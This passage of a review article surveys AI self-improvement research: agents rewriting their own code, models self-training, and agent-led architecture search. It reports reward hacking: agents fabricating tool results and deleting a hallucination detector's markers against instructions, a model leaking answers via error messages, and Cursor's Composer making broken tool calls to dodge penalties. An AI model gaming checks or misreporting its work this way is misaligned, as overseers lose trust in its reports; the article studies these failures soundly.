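| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | The agent that edits it, both models, the budgets and the rule for accepting edits |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The starting agent was deliberately simple. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and had one tool for running shell commands and another that could only show or overwrite whole files. The system produced one new agent in each of 80 rounds.

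The chance that version $i$ becomes a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its benchmark score and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. A version that scores 50% and has no children is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%. Once it has nine working children, the two are about equally likely. This keeps weaker versions in play, and it mattered in practice. The ancestors of the best agent include two edits that lowered the score, at rounds 4 and 56.

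Another model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement, as if to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, whatever its score.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

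| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best version is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best open-source agent that people had designed for the same model scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks, so the loop roughly caught up with human engineers.

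One edit let the agent view a range of lines in a file. Another let it replace a specific piece of text if that text occurred exactly once in the file. A third made the agent try again, up to three times in all, if its fix was empty or changed only test files. Later edits had the agent produce several solutions and ask a model to choose the best.

Some of the improvement came from spending more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, and an agent that makes several attempts at each bug scores higher partly because it uses more inference compute. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with a fixed editor cost about $10,000, so the comparison between them doesn't hold spending equal.

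The Polyglot score also partly reflects luck in selection. The search picked its winner using 50 tasks, on which that agent scored 38.0%. On the full benchmark it scored 30.7%, still more than double the starting agent's 14.2%.

### AIDE²: one agent rewrites another for eight days

Weco, a startup that sells a research agent, announced AIDE² in July 2026 and published the full paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, in September. The AIDE² loop has two levels. An inner agent gets a program and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a trained model, and tries edits until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, and the outer agent on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7.

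Each task has a public score, which the inner agent sees while it works, and a private score on data it never sees. The outer loop accepts a rewrite only if it raises the average private score. Every version has the same budget, so a higher score can't come just from using more resources, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine it could.

Weco's baseline was its own commercial agent, which people had engineered over two years. The company tested that agent, the starting agent and two of the evolved versions on four benchmarks that the search had not used. The benchmarks cover programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench), research codebases (FML-Bench) and weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2). The figures after ± are standard errors.

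| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The evolved agents clearly beat the agent they started from, but how they compare with human engineering is less clear. Weco's evidence that its own agent is a strong baseline comes from FML-Bench, where the final evolved agent only ties with it. The evolved agent's most convincing win is on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent does no better than the stripped-down starting agent, so two years of engineering seem not to have helped on that kind of task. The weather result rests on one task with three runs per agent.

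Weco claims to have reached only Level 1 on its four-level scale, which 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese article on how AI "teaches itself". At Level 0, AI can run the loop but people still improve the agent faster. At Level 1, the loop is a better use of money than human research. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements, and Level 3 requires progress to keep speeding up on the same budget. In its paper, Weco also says that the evolved code is hard to interpret, and that nobody knows which parts drive the gains and which are leftovers.

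The main run is also less self-referential than its name suggests. The human-built agent made all 99 proposals, and none of the accepted rewrites changed that agent. In this respect AIDE² is more like ADAS than like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Whether the gains carry over

An edit that helps only with the model and tasks used in the search is closer to memorizing an exam than to getting better at the work. The evidence on whether edits also help with other models and tasks is mostly encouraging, with some odd exceptions.

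Zhang, Hu and colleagues put other models into their best SWE-bench agent without changing its code. With o3-mini, it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0% for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 59.5% and 19.0%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini barely raised other models' scores on that benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Perhaps the search had mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

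The gains also transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score, while the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

AIDE² reports the most striking result. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 inside the evolved agent, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 inside the starting agent. Improving the agent therefore raised the score more than switching to the stronger model did. On MLE-Bench, however, the evolved agent made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

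Lee, Nair and colleagues report a smaller but broader effect. Their loop found one mathematics scaffold that raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. Their text classification results were less even, with an average gain of 7.7 points over the best human-designed scaffold. Scores rose by 16 points on criminal charges and 9 on diseases but fell by 2 on chemical reactions.

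### Whether later rounds improve faster

The Darwin Gödel Machine compares agents that edit themselves with a version in which the starting agent makes every edit, which is one test of whether the gains were recursive. With the starting agent as editor, gains tapered off early and the score on SWE-bench ended at 39%, compared with 50% for self-editing. Only 32.5% of the new agents in that version could still edit code, compared with 51.3% under self-editing. This is decent evidence that the evolved agents were better editors, though it comes from one SWE-bench run of each kind, at unequal cost.

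In a cleaner test, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evolved hyperagents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then had them produce agents for an unrelated job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents remained effective at improving agents for the new job. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes edits rather than the part that does tasks. During evolution, the editing part had acquired a lasting memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions, which are useful for improving almost anything. So the ability to improve agents can itself improve, though the researchers say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

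Weco tested this most directly in its "ignition test". It ran six 50-step searches starting from the version accepted at step 47, three with that version as the outer agent and three with the human-built agent. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The evolved agent got near its final score after about 20 steps, and the human-built one after about 40. That faster progress would be a real advantage if it held up, but with three runs per agent, Weco calls the result inconclusive.

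The held-out scores in the main AIDE² run show no sign of acceleration either. By step 47, the agent had made about 70% of its eventual gain on ALE-Bench and all or nearly all of its gain on the other three benchmarks.

These loops might slow down for at least two reasons. First, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's coding score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, which weakens the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* therefore rates an agent by its descendants' combined scores. Second, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. A Cambridge team with collaborators from NVIDIA and Flower Labs has a method meant to let agents keep improving past that point.

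### The housekeeping objection

A skeptic could see the accepted edits as ordinary software maintenance rather than steps toward superintelligence. Viewing a file by line number, for example, is a feature a competent engineer might have added in an afternoon. If most gains come from repairs like this, they will run out once the scaffold works properly, and a stronger model may need fewer such repairs.

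There is good evidence for this view. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a review on a personal blog, describes a system called LIFE-HARNESS whose developers examined thousands of failed runs. Faulty reasoning was the least common type of failure. Most of the rest were problems such as badly formed tool calls, outdated assumptions about other software, and context windows filled with clutter. In HarnessX, which the review also covers, evolving the scaffold helped the weakest models most. Zhang, Hu and colleagues themselves note that newer models do well on current coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds.

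AIDE² also did a lot of routine maintenance. Its starting agent put the full history of earlier attempts into its prompts, and in the ALE-Bench comparison across models, 48 of its runs stopped early because the prompt outgrew the context window. The evolved agent uses short summaries, which make prompts up to about 50 times shorter. It also has a rule for choosing its final answer, but when Weco replayed the rule, it had never changed a choice.

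But AIDE² also changed how the agent does research. The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far. The evolved one divides its effort among five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and favors those that have worked while still trying the others. Every five steps, it continues from the best solution with a different strategy, which helps when progress stalls. On the weather task, which was unlike anything in the search, both evolved versions found the same family of numerical changes in every run. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once.

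These changes were not obvious in advance. The outer agent also proposed evolving separate populations of solutions, holding tournaments judged by a model, and taking majority votes. These were reasonable ideas, but they lowered the score. A person could have thought of the winning search policy, but would still have needed to test it against the alternatives.

So the objection is largely right about the Darwin Gödel Machine's best-known edits, but only partly right about AIDE². Housekeeping can also be valuable. LIFE-HARNESS evolved its scaffold around a model with 4 billion weights, and the repairs carried over to 17 other models. If an AI company's research agents wasted half their budget on clutter, the company would get much more research from a tidier scaffold, even if no single edit looked impressive.

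### Raising the score without doing the task better

A loop that keeps whatever scores well will also keep tricks that fool the scoring. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine on a different problem. Their agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool and made up its results. The researchers wrote a detector for these false reports and rewarded agents that triggered it less. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits by removing the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The best agent without such a trick scored 1.67.

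The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. Gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it, so hiding the code reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In this case people caught the trick by reading the edit, which was short and in plain code.

*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports similar behavior in the Meta-Agent Challenge, where frontier models build agents from scratch. One of them found a way to make its own error messages reveal the answers. The review adds that stronger models game their tests more often and more subtly.

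Private tests stop some of these tricks from helping a rewrite get accepted. About a quarter of the AIDE² rewrites that ran properly but were not accepted had beaten the current best version on the public score. A loop without private tests could have kept them, and each would then have become the base for later edits.

Weco also checked for gaming on a kind of task that the search never used, writing fast code for graphics chips. An agent could see how fast its code ran in isolation, and Weco then measured how much of the speed-up remained when the code was used to train a real model. It counted a case as gaming if less than half remained or the code crashed, a definition that also includes code that is merely fragile. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent (about 21 of 38 cases) to 32% for the final one (12 cases), and was 39% for the human-built agent. Weco can't tell which edits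 were responsible. One candidate is an instruction in the evolved agent's prompts, which says that a private test will score the model's work and that it should prefer solutions that generalize.

Luck can still affect private test scores. Weco treats differences of 0.004 to 0.007 in the private score as small compared with the variation between runs, and the seven accepted rewrites raised the score by an average of only about 0.011 each. Some may have been accepted because of a lucky run, so the separate benchmarks are better evidence than the score that guided the search.

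The agent was also not completely separated from its test. The private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was helpful, and Weco points out that the agent could have exploited the fault instead. But an edit to the agent's code still affected how its own private test ran.

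## Models that update their own weights

The loops in the last section could rewrite nearly everything about an agent except its model. Changing the model takes a training algorithm, but the model can supply much of what the algorithm needs by writing training examples, labeling its own answers or making up problems. Researchers have built systems that do each of these, mostly with small models. The gains are often large in the first few rounds but much harder to sustain.

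### How training changes weights

Suppose the coding agent's model attempts one bug eight times and two of the fixes pass the tests. A single training step goes like this:

1. The model produces the eight fixes.
2. A scoring program gives a reward of 1 to the two that passed and 0 to the rest.
3. The training algorithm computes, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the expected reward. This set of directions and sizes is the gradient.
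4. The algorithm moves each weight a tiny distance in the direction that helps.

In symbols,

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \, \nabla_W \, \mathbb{E}[r],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the average reward over the model's outputs, $\nabla_W$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. It is around one millionth in some of the experiments below.

A popular version of this algorithm, GRPO, compares each output's score with the average for its group. The average here is 0.25, so a passing fix counts as +0.75 and a failing one as −0.25, before some rescaling. If all eight fixes had failed, or all eight had passed, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that bug. The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves about half the time.

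Supervised fine-tuning skips the scoring. Somebody supplies a text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that text more likely.

Adjusting every weight is expensive, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. One layer of a model might contain a matrix $W_\ell$ of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces it with

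$$W_\ell' = W_\ell + BA,$$

where $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, 128 times fewer than the full matrix. Engineers can also remove the adapter and get the old model back. While it is in place, though, it affects everything that passes through the layer. A talk summary from the conference organizer AI Engineer cites a speaker who considers such restricted updates cheaper and safer, but cautions that training fewer weights doesn't rule out regressions, where the new model does worse than the old one.

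### A model that writes its own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains a model to write something like study notes for itself. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. A program trains an adapter on the passage and the list, and the adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the program picks the list that led to the best answers and fine-tunes the model to write more lists like it. The outer loop therefore trains the model to produce better updates, which is closer to recursion than training it on more facts.

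They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset:

| Training material | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% |

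About half of the gain came from notes the model could write at the start. Two rounds of 50 passages each supplied the other half, and further rounds added little.

A second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. The model chose from tools that people had written, such as rotating the example grids or changing the learning rate. After training, 72.5% of its choices (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The 40 attempts covered eight puzzles that Zweiger and colleagues had picked because this small model could solve them with the right settings. The model learned to configure its own training, but not as well as people, whose settings let it solve all eight.

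SEAL is also slow. To score one set of notes, the program has to fine-tune and test a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with five sets for each of 50 passages would take two to three hours if the program scored them one at a time, even with a small model and short passages.

### Training on the problem at hand

The settings that let the model solve all eight puzzles come from test-time training, in which a program adapts the model's weights to the current input. For an ARC puzzle, the program rotates and flips a few worked examples to make many, trains an adapter on them, and then has the model answer. Llama-3.2-1B solved none of the puzzles when it only read the examples in its prompt, so here it needed changed weights to solve them.

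Those puzzles come with worked examples, but many problems don't. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such problems called test-time reinforcement learning. It has the model answer each problem 64 times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the answers that match it.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2% over 80 training episodes. On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, ten episodes raised the score from 46.7% to 83.4%. The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model was tested on the same problems it trained on, but it trained without their answers. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on others, so it wasn't just memorizing those problems.

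A model can learn from its own majority votes even when most of them are wrong. At the start on AIME, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers were scattered. If the right answer is 204 and the vote picks 113, an answer of 58 still gets a reward of 0, which is correct because 58 is also wrong. The vote also improves as the model does. In one run, a model with 1.5 billion weights finished more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score.

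Some of the improvement may come only from shorter answers. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-weight model's answers shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072, so the model probably ran out of room fairly often before training. It also gained 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method depends on what the model already knows, which suggests that it brings out existing ability more than it adds to it.

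*Learning on the Job* (2025) trains the model on the most relevant tasks from an existing collection. With Qwen3-8B, this beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Training on these tasks first and then on the majority votes gave the best mathematics results.

### Self-play without a problem set

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the model make up the problems too. They start with two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

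$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. A question that splits the Solver five to five earns the maximum, and one on which all ten answers agree earns nothing. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps those where three to seven answers agree, and the Solver trains on them with the majority answers as labels.

After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6% to between 49% and 50%. But in *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same method on the same model and measured a rise from 46.2% to 49.1%. The two results differ mainly in the starting score, so about half of the original gain may depend on how the model was tested before this training.

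*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one model to both write and solve coding tasks, and checks the answers by running the code. When Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, Absolute Zero scored 46.4% on the mathematics benchmarks. Its labels are more reliable than the other method's, but it trains the model on code rather than mathematics.

### Who chooses the update rule

| Method | What the model supplies | What people wrote and fixed |
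|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Training text, or settings from a menu | The fine-tuning procedure, the menu, and the questions and answers used for scoring |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | Answers, and labels through voting | The problems, the voting rule, the training algorithm and its settings |
| R-Zero | Problems, answers and labels | Both reward formulas, the filter, the prompts and the training algorithm |

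None of these models chooses its own update rule. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model's self-edit could in principle be any program, but that in both SEAL and the paper's own experiments, the model can supply only data and settings for a fixed procedure.

The parts of the training setup that the model doesn't change matter a lot. Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO and another standard algorithm, found the training unstable, and switched to a simpler one. Some of Zuo and colleagues' runs failed because of a poor batch size or sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied the answers are. People diagnosed and fixed these problems, so in Yuan's terms, much of the improving mechanism is still outside the agent.

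### Why long runs get worse

R-Zero's gains don't last. Its 4-billion-weight model peaked in round three. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the model's score fell from 49.1% to 42.9% by round five, and Li and colleagues measured 34.6% by round ten, well below the untrained model. Larger models peak later. The smallest one that Huang and colleagues tried, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round.

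Bad labels may contribute to the decline, but they can't fully explain it. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of majority answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell from 79% to 63%. In a separate check, however, the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-weight model kept improving until only 49% were.

Li and colleagues found that many of the questions were invalid because they had missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's filter made this worse, and only 27.6% of the questions it kept in round five were valid. The filter selects questions that split the vote, and questions with no right answer tend to do so, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove ambiguous questions. To test whether invalid questions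 do harm, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The model scored 46.5% when 507 invalid questions were left in and 49.9% when they were repaired.

The questions also became repetitive. By round five, the five most common types made up 69% of a sample, up from 17%. R-Zero's penalty missed this because it compares wording, and the Challenger kept rephrasing the same exercise.

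Their own system, R-Quest, trains the Solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to spot repeats. Over ten rounds, its score never fell below R-Zero's best, and it finished at 51.9%. This is the best evidence so far that developers can prevent the decline. It is weaker evidence that the model keeps improving, because R-Quest had already reached 51.6% within the first five rounds. The loop also had outside help at the start, when GPT-5.6-Sol, a far stronger model, labeled the examples that taught the Solver to recognize invalid questions.

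Other fixes score higher in the papers that introduce them than in later comparisons. *R-Diverse* reports 52.6% after five rounds, while Li and colleagues got at most 49.8% from the same method.

A model's gains from self-training can level off simply because it has learned most of what its data can teach. This apparently happened in *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains a model to reason about geographic images without labels. On a fixed dataset, test accuracy rose from 63.2% after round one to 71.3% after round six, but the gains shrank. When the researchers kept adding new data, the model continued to improve substantially. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), further training on data the model has mostly learned amounts to self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself.

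### When the majority is wrong

Voting fails worst when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how that answer wins the vote, training rewards it, and it wins by more in the next round.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote among a model's own answers can go wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the wrong answer will sometimes win a vote of ten by luck, and more votes would fix that. If the percentages are reversed, more votes only make the wrong result more certain. Wang and colleagues argue that a model generally can't detect this second kind of error without outside information, so their method addresses only the first, by making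 smaller updates when a vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

The other remedies from 2026 fit this analysis. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, which reduces noise but can't help when the model is confidently wrong. Checking answers with outside tools can correct a wrong majority answer, because the tools add information the model lacked. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model's labels became more accurate over three rounds as training moved toward harder problems. So label quality doesn't have to fall as it did in R-Zero, at least over a few rounds on an existing set of problems.

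### Forgetting

A model uses the same weights for every task, so training it on a new task can worsen its performance on old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Zweiger and colleagues trained a SEAL model on one passage after another and retested it on the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into new training. R-Quest does this with 10% of its data so that the Solver keeps its ability to reject bad questions. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) applies replay to agents already in use, storing their past runs and repeatedly training on them in the background. It reports that these agents forgot less than agents that learned only through their prompts, the opposite of what one might expect, but the result comes from a single adversarial task. These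 studies show that replay helps in small experiments, but none shows a model learning from months of varied work without forgetting anything.

### Why deployed models stay frozen

Most companies still train their models offline and then freeze them, which AI Engineer describes as the conventional pattern. Forgetting is one reason, but companies would have good reasons to freeze models even without it.

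A server loads one copy of the weights and uses it for many people at once. If the model learned from one customer's session, its answers to everyone else would change too, and a malicious customer could train it to behave badly. Giving each customer a separate copy would avoid this, but a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Adapters are much smaller, but the company would still have to store, test and update one for each customer.

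Every update also requires new tests. A change meant to improve bug fixing could affect medical answers or refusals of dangerous requests, and nobody can check for that by reading the new weights. A company that updated its model every night would have to repeat its capability and safety tests every night, or sell a model whose behavior it was no longer sure of.

Training also needs more hardware than running a model, because the computer has to hold the gradient and several running totals as well as the weights. In a common setup, this takes about 16 bytes per weight instead of two, or roughly 430 gigabytes for the 27-billion-weight model. Companies therefore tend to train on separate machines with separate permissions, and an agent that only sends requests to a model cannot change the model's weights.

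### A coding model retrained every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, comes closest to an exception. It described its method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, a site that teaches machine learning. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its Composer model, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important got worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

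In a comparison on live users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they come from real work rather than a benchmark. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and credits that model's larger improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

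Composer's weights are still frozen between releases, and Cursor's staff, not the model, designed the rewards and tests. The startup Trajectory updates its models less often. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* reports that the company updates them once a week and hopes eventually to do so daily.

Frequent training on live users also gives the model new ways to raise its reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was then not penalized for failing. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second problem while monitoring how often the model edited code, and they changed the reward before the model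 stopped editing almost entirely.

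## AI systems that design and train their successors

Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day, but each has the same architecture as the last. Making a successor can also mean designing a new network, writing the code that trains it, and running experiments to choose between alternatives. At the largest AI companies, agents now write most of the code and help run the experiments. Agents have also designed architectures that outperform human-designed ones, though the published results come from models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

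### The three parts of an architecture search

A network's architecture specifies what each layer computes, how wide it is and how signals pass between layers. Training sets the weights, but the architecture determines how many there are and what the network can do with them.

A program that searches for architectures has three parts. The first is a search space, which is the set of designs the program can try, such as every network of 20 layers in which each layer is one of five types. That space contains $5^{20}$ designs, or about 95 trillion, so the second part is a search method for choosing which ones to try. The third is a way to estimate a design's performance that takes far less compute than a full training run, usually by briefly training a small version and scoring it.

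If $A$ is the search space and $\hat{J}(a)$ is the cheap estimate for design $a$, the program looks for

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \hat{J}(a).$$

The developer wants the design with the highest $J(a)$, the quality after full training at full size. The search is useful only if $\hat{J}$ and $J$ rank designs in roughly the same order, and often they don't. For example, a design that learns fast may score highest on every short test and then fall behind in a long run.

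Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google made this kind of search famous in 2016. They trained one neural network to write descriptions of others, rewarded it for the accuracy of the results, and tested 12,800 image classifiers using 800 graphics chips. Later methods needed far less computation because all the candidates shared one set of weights. Engineers widely adopted a few of the designs found by automated search, such as the image model EfficientNet. But people designed the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, and a decade of automated search has not replaced it.

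One reason is that people also designed the search spaces, mostly from parts they already knew to work. Almost any design in such a space is decent, and none is very different from what people would have built. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random did about as well as the leading search methods. A new architecture also has to compete with the Transformer, for which engineers have spent years tuning chips and software. And while researchers were searching for slightly better networks, companies got much larger gains by making existing networks bigger.

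Language models loosen the first of these limits because they can write any architecture as code, but the older methods are still useful. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model writes a working network and turns it into a search space with replaceable parts, and a conventional search then looks for the best combination. The system beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks. The language model quickly found a strong design and then stalled, after which switching to conventional search gained more than using the same resources to ask the model for further designs. The tasks were fairly small, and when the researchers repeated six of them with ten random seeds each, the conventional search gave a significant gain on only three.

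### ASI-ARCH and the problem of picking winners

In July 2025, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* presented ASI-ARCH as the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". The system worked on linear attention. A standard Transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at every token. This takes much less computation for long texts, but the model can lose details that no longer fit in the memory.

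ASI-ARCH divides the work among three language model roles. A "Researcher" reads past results and papers and suggests a change, an "Engineer" writes the code and repairs it when it crashes, and an "Analyst" writes a memo for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments using 20,000 hours of chip time and produced 106 designs that the paper calls state of the art. On the project page *ASI-Arch*, co-author Weixian Xu says much of this exploration used models with only 20 million weights.

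Many readers found the claims overblown. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter suspected that the designs all performed about equally and that the winners scored higher by chance. This is a serious possibility in any large search. According to *ASI-Arch Does This Hold Up*, the system retrained about 400 promising candidates at a larger size. If all 400 were only as good as the human baseline and each measured score had some random error, about 200 would still beat the baseline, and the best would beat it by roughly three standard deviations of the noise.

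*ASI-Arch Does This Hold Up* is a weak source, a short post that LessWrong's moderators rejected for quality, but it makes two points worth taking seriously. First, the score that guided the search included a grade for "architectural quality" from another language model, so a well-argued proposal could score higher without working better. Second, the ASI-Arch paper's "scaling law for scientific discovery" is a straight line on one graph of the number of winning designs against computing time. Luck alone would also produce a straight line, because if each experiment has a fixed chance $q$ of producing a winner, $n$ experiments give about $qn$ winners, whether or not the winners are any good.

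The designs may still be good. To find out, researchers need to retrain the winners with fresh random seeds, preferably at a larger size, and see if they still win.

### Larger tests in 2026

In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) scaled agent-made designs up to 3 billion weights. In their first system, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents have 24 hours to combine basic building blocks in models with a few million weights. The system then extrapolates the best designs to larger sizes. This produced 14 architectures, including variants of the Transformer and hybrids of the Transformer and Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text.

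At 1 billion weights, these designs consistently did better in pre-training than the architecture of Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024. The two that the researchers highlight for downstream tasks improved accuracy by 2.4% and 3.8%. In the second system, AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote attention mechanisms from scratch. On two long-text tasks, their best attempts came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs. The agents therefore beat a human design when they rearranged known parts but fell slightly short when they had to invent a mechanism, though this comparison is loose because the tests and the human designs were different.

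In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) returned to ASI-ARCH's problem with a much stronger model and far fewer experiments. They used 16 research agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra, and a budget of 80 research attempts. Each agent received a different scientific background. For example, the one with a background in Bayesian filtering had notes on how to tell an isolated outlier from a lasting change. The same problem arises in choosing what to overwrite in a memory.

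One agent at a time proposes a design. The selection rule favors agents whose recent proposals helped but still gives turns to those with few attempts. Two reviewers then check the mathematics and the novelty, the proposer revises the design, and another agent writes the code. The system drops a design if a training step takes at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. It trains the rest at 150 million weights and measures how much each one improves on the baseline's error in predicting text, accuracy on common-sense questions, and success at retrieving a detail from a long text. It divides each improvement by a fixed number to put the three on a common scale, then averages them to get the design's score. An agent earns credit only for the amount by which its design beats the best score so far. If the best score is 1.2, a new design that scores 1.5 earns 0.3, and one that scores 1.0 earns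 nothing, even though it beats the baseline.

The baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, stores associations in a matrix and reads them out according to the current token's query. The agents' best design adds a vector that contributes to the output regardless of the query. At 1.3 billion weights, it beat the baseline in every category that Liu, An and colleagues tested. This is better evidence than ASI-ARCH offers, because the design kept its advantage at nearly nine times its original size, and because every design had the same training compute, so one that needed more compute per token was trained on less text.

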